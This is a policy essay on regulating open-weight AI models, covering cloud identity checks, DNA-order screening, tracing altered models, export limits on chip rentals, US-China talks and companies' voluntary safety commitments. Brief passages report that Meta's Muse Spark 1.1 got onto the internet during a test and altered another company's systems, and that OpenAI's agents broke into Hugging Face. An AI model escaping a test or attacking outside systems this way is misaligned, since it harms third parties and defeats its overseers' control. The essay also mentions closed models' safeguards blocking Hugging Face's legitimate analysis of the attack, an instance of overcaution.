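Banks must verify their customers' identities, and a government could require cloud providers to do the same. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required similar checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a model it covered.

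Both proposals were aimed at training, which uses enormous amounts of computing power. Someone who rents 25 chips for a day to run or alter the large model uses at most about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is less than 1/100,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so a check designed to find the largest training runs would not detect this customer. To find such customers, a provider would have to check everyone who rents a few servers for a day, most of whom are firms, researchers and students doing ordinary work.

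How much privacy customers lose depends on what the provider has to collect. If it only verifies a name and stores it with the rental dates, it learns little more than many providers already know from a business account. Investigators could then identify the customer after a crime, ideally with a court order. But the provider would also hold identity documents that thieves could steal, and a journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to leave a name.

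Monitoring what customers do on the machines would be far more intrusive. C might rent a server so that no outsider sees its patients' notes. Monitoring would also produce many false alarms, because a security team studying an attack may look much like an attacker.

Identity checks on rentals of enough computing power to run the biggest models therefore seem easier to justify than checks on every customer, and much easier than routine inspection. They would still miss a lot, because a customer can use a false identity, go through a reseller or rent from a provider in another country. They would do almost nothing about sexual deepfakes, because people can make those with models that run on home computers.

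### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

A person with a plan for a biological weapon still has to make it in a laboratory and may need to order DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, a specialist reviews the order and may ask who the customer is and what the work is for. The check is the same whether the customer used A's model, D's altered copy or no AI at all.

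Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A 2024 US framework added an indirect duty by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. It did not bind privately funded customers, who could still look for a supplier that did not. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act.

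A legal duty on every DNA supplier to screen orders would close the most obvious gap, at least within one country. Unscreened DNA could still come from a careless foreign supplier or a laboratory's own synthesis machine unless the law covered those too. Screening software can also miss a dangerous sequence that someone has changed, and some biological and chemical attacks do not require synthetic DNA.

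Other kinds of harm offer fewer such opportunities. A hacker needs no special material, but one who demands a ransom has to turn it into spendable money, and many cryptocurrency exchanges must identify their customers. Making a sexual deepfake takes only a photograph and a computer. The next business that can act is the platform where the image appears, after it has been made.

### Tracing an altered model to its source

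A platform that removes a model needs a way to recognise copies of it. The simplest is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files never do. 404 Media used hashes to match deleted Civitai models to their copies on Hugging Face. A list of hashes would let every platform block exact copies easily, without anyone having to store the banned models. But anyone could evade the block by changing a single number in the weights, because the altered file would have a new hash.

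To recognise an altered copy, an investigator can compare the weights themselves. Suppose D's fine-tuning shifts B's weights by 1% of their overall size, in a direction unrelated to their original values. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated sets, would then be

1 / √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995

Two models trained from scratch by different developers would normally score close to zero, so an investigator could hardly confuse the two cases. D could disguise the relationship by reordering the model's internal parts without changing its answers. Some comparisons allow for reordering, but merging several models makes their results less certain. These comparisons don't work on a distilled model, because it has its own weights.

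B could also hide a fingerprint in the model before release, for instance by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. An investigator could then check for the fingerprint in a model that a company offers as a service, without seeing the model's weights. Later training may erase the fingerprint, though, and anyone who discovers it can try to remove it.

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes on a large platform. If it wrongly matched one unrelated model in 1,000, it would produce about 3,000 false matches across Hugging Face's three million repositories. A platform could use such a test to select models for human review, but it should not delete models on that evidence alone.

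Tracing is also of limited use for finding D. Many uploaders state which model they started from, as 92% of those in Wang and colleagues' collection did. Knowing that D altered B's model does not reveal who D is, so an investigator still needs the platform's account records, a payment or a cloud provider's customer file. If the police have only a fake image or a piece of malicious software, they may not be able to tell which model produced it.

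## Can rules reach developers abroad or without a known name?

An investigator who traces D's altered model back to B's weights has found a company with a known name and address, but in another country. A state may make laws about foreign conduct that affects people on its territory, but its officials can't collect a fine or search an office abroad unless the other government lets them. In practice, the state has to use something B wants from it as leverage, or act through businesses within its reach.

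| Measure | Who carries it out | What B could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on selling in the country | The regulator | Customers there |
| Removal of an app | Apple, Google and other app stores | Users of its own service |
| A ban on government use | Public agencies and their contractors | Government work |
| Sanctions | Banks, suppliers and business partners | Payments, parts and partnerships |
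| Limits on computing power | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | The means to train its next model |

None of these measures deletes a copy of the weights that somebody has already downloaded.

### A representative in Europe

The EU's AI Act tries to give regulators a local contact for foreign developers. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the European AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

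Article 54 exempts providers of models with a fully open licence and published weights from appointing a representative, unless the models pose systemic risk. B's model falls below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for that risk, so B needs no representative if it uses such a licence. The exemption saves small laboratories a real expense, but it leaves the Office with nobody in Europe to contact about B.

The Office can still write to B directly. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks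 with the Office.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The article does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of them publishes its model weights. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported in October that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

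The Commission could go further under Article 93, which lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order to B would not affect the copies that European firms already hold.

European officials can at least study a foreign open-weight model without its developer's help. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre have begun testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which cites Politico. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with the Chinese developers.

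### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered a free chatbot app. Italy's data protection authority asked what the app did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

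DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. In February 2025 the company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads of its app on the regulator's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April.

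R1's weights stayed online throughout, and anyone in Rome or Seoul could download them. The regulators had little reason to object, because they were concerned about data leaving the country, and running a private copy sends no data to DeepSeek. The cases are good evidence that a state can make a foreign company change an app if the company wants customers there. Because none of these regulators tried to remove the weights, the cases offer little evidence of whether a state could.

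### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and notes that developers anywhere, including in the United States, may use, copy, modify and distribute it.

This model's size makes its use somewhat easier to regulate. Even stored at half a byte per parameter, it needs 18 data-centre chips, which rent for about $36 an hour in total, so most users will depend on a hosting or cloud company that a government can regulate.

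K3 may also be large enough that Moonshot needs a European representative, however open the model's licence is. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3.2% of its weights for each token. If K3 uses the same share, it has about 90 billion active parameters, and its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 19 trillion tokens. That much training data is plausible for a model of this size, but this is only an estimate.

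The release intensified the American debate over banning Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models on national security grounds to banning all of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were also lobbying privately for restrictions on the Chinese models, which undercut them on price. The Decoder adds that K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks, so the security case depended largely on what later models might do.

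The United States has no blanket ban on Chinese AI models, and one would be hard to write. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out that the models' weights are freely available online and that a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, thinks the administration may also worry about start-ups that rely on these models. Both suggest using purchasing rules to discourage government suppliers from using Chinese AI, and publishing findings about security risks.

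Congress has mostly taken the same approach. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would list AI systems from foreign adversaries and bar federal agencies from using them in most circumstances. FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI* also describes narrower bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian systems.

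On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees called for much wider restrictions that would keep Chinese models out of all federal systems and contract work, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, compares the models with Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked.

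The comparison is only partly convincing. A telephone company that buys a mast needs the manufacturer for parts and updates, whereas K3's weights run without Moonshot. A mast is also much easier to find than a model. The House investigators concluded that Chinese models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. For example, the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on a Kimi model, and a government office that banned "Chinese AI" might not recognise the Kimi model under that name.

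A ban on government use also places no duty on Moonshot. Officials have to stop using K3, but the company can still publish it and anyone can still alter it. The ban may protect government data without making the model harder for criminals to use.

Sanctions would apply to the company itself. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed a bill against foreign companies that improperly copy American models through distillation. It would have the government consider putting offenders on a trade blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Because the bill would penalise a way of making a model, it would not cover a developer that trained an equally dangerous model without copying anyone.

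### Cutting off the next model

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by renting those chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that exporters need a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary is in a third country. A Chinese developer could still rent time on chips someone else owned.

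A new Commerce rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another listed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The rule also covers access through middlemen and adds together the computing power of data centres that share a workload. An operator that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts to supply that much.

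The limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips perform

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate, a developer would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and a little over a year to reach 10²⁵. But a developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. C's fine-tuning run would take one minute. The rule therefore seriously hinders the largest training runs but does almost nothing to stop developers from altering existing models.

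Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person who says the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to at least 12 if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

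Reuters published these forecasts from unnamed people when the rule was a week old. Some operators also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission for services they already provide, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. But if the forecast for K4 is right, a delay of about six months would give defenders roughly as much extra time as the lag between open and closed models already does.

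The delay may be shorter for other developers. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, and Chinese companies are looking for data centres in Europe and the United States to use through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Huawei planned to make only around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese developers want. Chan told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. This measure may become less effective as the United States uses it more often.

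Its legal basis is also uncertain. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers. Congress may settle the matter. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties are pushing to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal under discussion would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

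The rule's official aim is to protect American technology. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that existing restrictions on such technology must not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

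Safety is part of the argument for the rule, but whether the rule applies depends on where a company is based and how much computing power it uses, not on whether it meets a minimum safety standard. Moonshot would face the same limit even if it tested every model thoroughly and kept all its weights private, while an American company could publish a more dangerous model without being covered. BIS will consider requests case by case, so it could in principle grant more computing power to developers that accept safety testing. That would give Moonshot a reason to behave more safely, which the rule alone does not.

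The rule also does nothing about K3, which people have been downloading since July.

### Training a model without a data centre

None of these measures reach D, because D sells nothing, has no government customers and needs few chips. For now, D depends on a company like B to publish a capable model. If such companies stopped publishing models, a group of strangers might try to train their own by combining their computers over the internet.

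Training a model over the internet is difficult because the participants must exchange so much data. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips in one building exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 144 GB, which would take more than three hours to upload at 100 megabits per second. Newer methods let each participant train a separate copy for many steps and then send a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. If the summary is 1% of the full size, it uploads in about two minutes, and the chips can spend most of their time training.

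A project called Covenant used a method of this kind to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and published the result in March 2026. It appears to be the largest documented run in which anyone with suitable hardware could take part. By the usual formula, it used

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is nearly five times the 10²³ FLOP in the European guidance on general-purpose models, but about 5% of the threshold for systemic risk and 0.5% of the American threshold. B's model used about eleven times as much compute.

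In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs in data centres. If the twentyfold rate continued from Covenant's model, a decentralised run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and 10²⁶ in less than two. It would take longer to catch up with the leading companies, whose training runs are also growing. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant's model. A gap of that size would take about five years to close at those two growth rates.

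The trend is unlikely to continue for so long, because each increase requires more hardware as well as better methods. At the speed assumed earlier, a project would need about 29,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and renting them would cost about $139 million. A run of 10²⁵ would need 2,900 chips and about $14 million. Slow connections would raise both figures. Covenant's participants contributed data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own. A project that pays people for the use of such chips also creates financial records.

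Somebody also has to write the software, choose the training data and announce the run. Covenant's organisers did this publicly, so a regulator could contact them. A floor could place its duties mainly on organisers, and bind participants only if they knew, or had good reason to know, that the project was breaking a rule. Otherwise a person who lent a machine for a weekend would be liable for data someone else chose. If the organisers hid their identities and paid participants in cryptocurrency, a regulator would face the same problem as with D.

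For now, an anonymous group with bad intentions has little reason to train its own model, because it can download K3 for free and K3 is almost certainly much better than anything the group could train. Decentralised training would matter more if a floor kept the most dangerous weights off the internet, because it would then be one of the few ways left to obtain such weights.

### The same rules, enforced at home

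The Chinese government can enforce rules on Moonshot more easily than the United States or the European Union can. It can inspect the company's offices, fine it and stop it from publishing a model, just as the United States can regulate A. If both governments adopted the same short list of rules, each could enforce it on its own developers without an international regulator. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions works in a similar way, since states agreed on one text but largely leave it to national courts to punish people who break it.

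Computer crime offers a closer precedent. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to ban certain acts in their own law, including distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the distributor intends others to use them that way. Members must also help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence. The United States and most European countries have joined, but China and Russia have not, so the convention would help little with a Chinese developer.

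Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two researchers on AI governance, argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Their main reason is that researchers in either country can download the other's models and check them against a shared standard, without inspectors or much trust. Both governments also support open models for economic reasons, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models.

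One proposal is to begin with a technical working group that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practices. The group could later develop common standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps agree on limits that no developer should cross. It would start without a formal treaty, which would avoid a long negotiation but leave the standards without legal force.

The argument about verification is good but has one large gap. Outsiders can test an open-weight model only after its developer has published the weights, which nobody can then take back. The test could still show that Moonshot had broken the rules, which might make Beijing stricter about the next release. To prevent the first violation, each government would have to test its own country's models before publication, and the other would have to trust the results or gain early access. The two countries would also need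 to agree on what counts as dangerous. Loke and Casper themselves warn that either country might use safety standards against the other.

The official talks have not gone that far. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that, after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim is hard to reconcile with publishing weights that anyone can download, and the American government exempts open-weight models even from its voluntary testing.

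In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said at the same time that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By November the plan was for a dialogue in Shenzhen on shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the topics planned, testing methods are closest to what Loke and Casper propose.

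Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the computing rule took effect. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both of them wanted regulation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and that his foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the computing rule. None of these accounts mentions a common rule for developers.

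Even the incident channel depends on domestic law that is still incomplete. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. California already requires such reports, but no general federal law does. Similarly, an agreement between presidents on a floor would not bind B until B's own country turned it into law.

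Each government also has a reason to wait for the other, since a country that restricts publication alone loses business while D downloads a foreign model. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions avoids this problem because its obligations don't depend on reciprocity. A state could likewise adopt AI prohibitions that require little sacrifice, such as the ban on training with nerve-agent data, without waiting for other states. It would be much harder to persuade a government to hold back its most popular open-weight models if other governments did not do the same.

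Shared prohibitions would also help with D, who is subject to the criminal law of some country. Many extradition treaties apply only if the act is a crime in both countries, and police often must meet the same condition before searching a home or seizing a computer for a foreign investigator. If D's country had adopted the ban, its authorities could act on a request from abroad or prosecute D themselves, once someone had identified D.

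## Do voluntary agreements add to the floor?

A government can ask B for a promise even when it can't force B to obey a law. Since 2024, AI companies have signed several sets of promises that go well beyond a floor, such as hiring an outside auditor or holding back a model that turns out to be too dangerous. In this design, these fuller commitments serve the same role as special agreements under Common Article 3. Most of the signatories resemble A, and few of their promises deal with weights that anyone can download.

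### What companies promised in 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains two main promises. Each company would set thresholds above which it considered a severe risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. It would also publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", but did not have to let anyone check their work.

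Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) all publish weights, and all three signed the commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the 16 signatories. The commitments hardly deal with publication, since the promises to protect weights cover only "unreleased" ones and so end when a company publishes them.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign a Chinese counterpart in December 2024, when 17 companies, including Zhipu, made safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and disclose more about their models. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to hold back a model that crossed a danger threshold.

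That omission matters because so many people build on Chinese models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute think tank, reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times Meta's total.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the transparency chapter exempts open-source models that don't pose such a risk. If B signed the Code and used a fully open licence, it would have to follow little more than the copyright chapter.

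The safety chapter is much more demanding than the Seoul commitments. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must bring in independent evaluators and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by someone who gave feedback on the drafts, notes that the Code covers four kinds of risk by default: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. At the time, no company's own framework fully covered all four.

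Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the large Chinese developers did not sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must prove its compliance another way.

### The American tests that leave out open weights

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval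 of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, nevertheless describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

Outsiders know little about how the tests work. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

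On 4 August, officials told leading American companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The decision was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

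There is a practical case for leaving out the Chinese developers. Moonshot was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. American officials can test its weights after they are published, but that is too late to stop a dangerous release.

The exemption is harder to defend for an American company. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* uses Meta as its example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the exemption would let Meta skip the government's tests for that model, even though it could not withdraw the weights once they were published.

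Supporters of open weights argue that they improve security. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Manhattan Institute gives the example of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so it finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. That is a strong reason to let developers publish weights, but not to let them skip a 30-day test first.

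### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into systems unexpectedly. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check these controls, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

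Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could each measure something different. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

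Five of the six signatories have published weights for some of their models. They can follow the accord's rules for monitoring models in use when the models run on their own services, but not when other people run copies.

| Agreement | Open-weight developers that signed | Open-weight developers that did not | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, among others | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | None required |
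| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, among others | Western developers | No independent audit required |
| EU Code of Practice, as of August 2025 | Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | The European AI Office, plus independent evaluators for models with systemic risk |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Open-weight models exempt | Open-weight models exempt | The NSA, for closed models only |
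| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft and all Chinese developers | An auditor that each company hires |

### Have companies kept their promises?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had done so by December 2025. Ten were among the 16 original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on the list, ten months after the deadline. At least four of those six publish model weights.

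This does not prove that open-weight developers are worse at keeping promises. Meta and Google also publish weights, and both are on the list. One of the six may also have a policy that METR did not count. Z.ai has since helped write the November 2026 framework for open-weight models, but that document recommends steps to developers in general rather than making promises about Z.ai's own models.

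Some companies also promise more than others in their published frameworks. At Seoul, the companies agreed to stop both development and deployment if they could not control the risk. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but found neither in Cohere's.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used a detailed marking scheme to score 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onward, based on what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still be protecting its weights. But if outsiders can't tell whether it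 is, the promise gives them little assurance.

Companies were also slow to give outsiders access to their models. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to allow testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

Anthropic withdrew one of the most demanding promises, a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor overtake it. But it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on what other companies do, which is the kind of reciprocity rejected when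 Common Article 3 was drafted.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts how OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning training and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework contained conditions for halting development, which may have made the decision easier. But the attack was already public when OpenAI acted, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would pause based on its own test results alone.

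So far, companies seem better at publishing documents than at keeping promises that slow them down or reduce their advantage over competitors. There is little evidence, and most of it concerns what companies disclose. Geneva Call, by contrast, sends people to check whether an armed group has destroyed its mines.

### Holding a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. The law, as quoted by METR, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Each developer decides much of what its framework contains, but the state can fine it for not following that framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

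The company can also rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed version within 30 days and give its reasons, but does not require it to keep the old promises. A company can also keep a pledge in a voluntary document outside the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so it probably broke no law when it dropped the pledge to pause two months later.

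A law of this kind may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. If the state can fine a company for missing a test it promised to run every three months, its lawyers may change the next version to promise tests "as appropriate". SB 53 limits this by listing subjects every framework must address, such as how the company defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but it can't make a company set itself a demanding standard.

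SB 53 doesn't apply to B, whose model is too small, but the law against deceptive business practices may, since the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it against companies of any size. If C falsely told clinics that it had tested its software for safety, the Commission could act against it even if C had signed no voluntary agreement. Baker Botts reports that the Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission has not established that breaking a promise in the White House accord would count as deception, and the accord's wording is so general that a breach might be hard to prove.

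### Making compliance easier to prove

The EU Code gives companies a different reason to keep their promises. Suppose a company must show the European AI Office that it has adequately reduced a systemic risk. The Act does not spell out what is adequate, so the company could spend months arguing about it. If it has signed the Code, it can show that it followed the Code's listed steps. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, stresses that companies may also comply by other appropriate methods, so they are free not to sign.

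The Act lets a company rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. Only companies that follow those standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they are obeying the law. AI Frontiers slightly overstates the benefit of following the Code by using that term for it. Following the Code's copyright chapter also does not guarantee full legal compliance.

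The benefit exists only because there is an underlying legal duty. The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers doubts that this will deter companies whose expenses already far exceed their revenue. Even so, that maximum is at least 15 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

For the same reason, the Code attracts companies that have to prove they comply with the law. B's model falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so signing the safety chapter would not make compliance any easier for B. An easier way to prove compliance could attract smaller developers only if they already had a legal duty and found it hard to prove they had met it.

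### Trading antitrust protection for open models

A government can also offer a benefit unrelated to proving compliance. Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law, which stops competitors from making agreements that harm customers. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate to slow development of the most advanced models until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exceptions for joint research only partly protect the companies.

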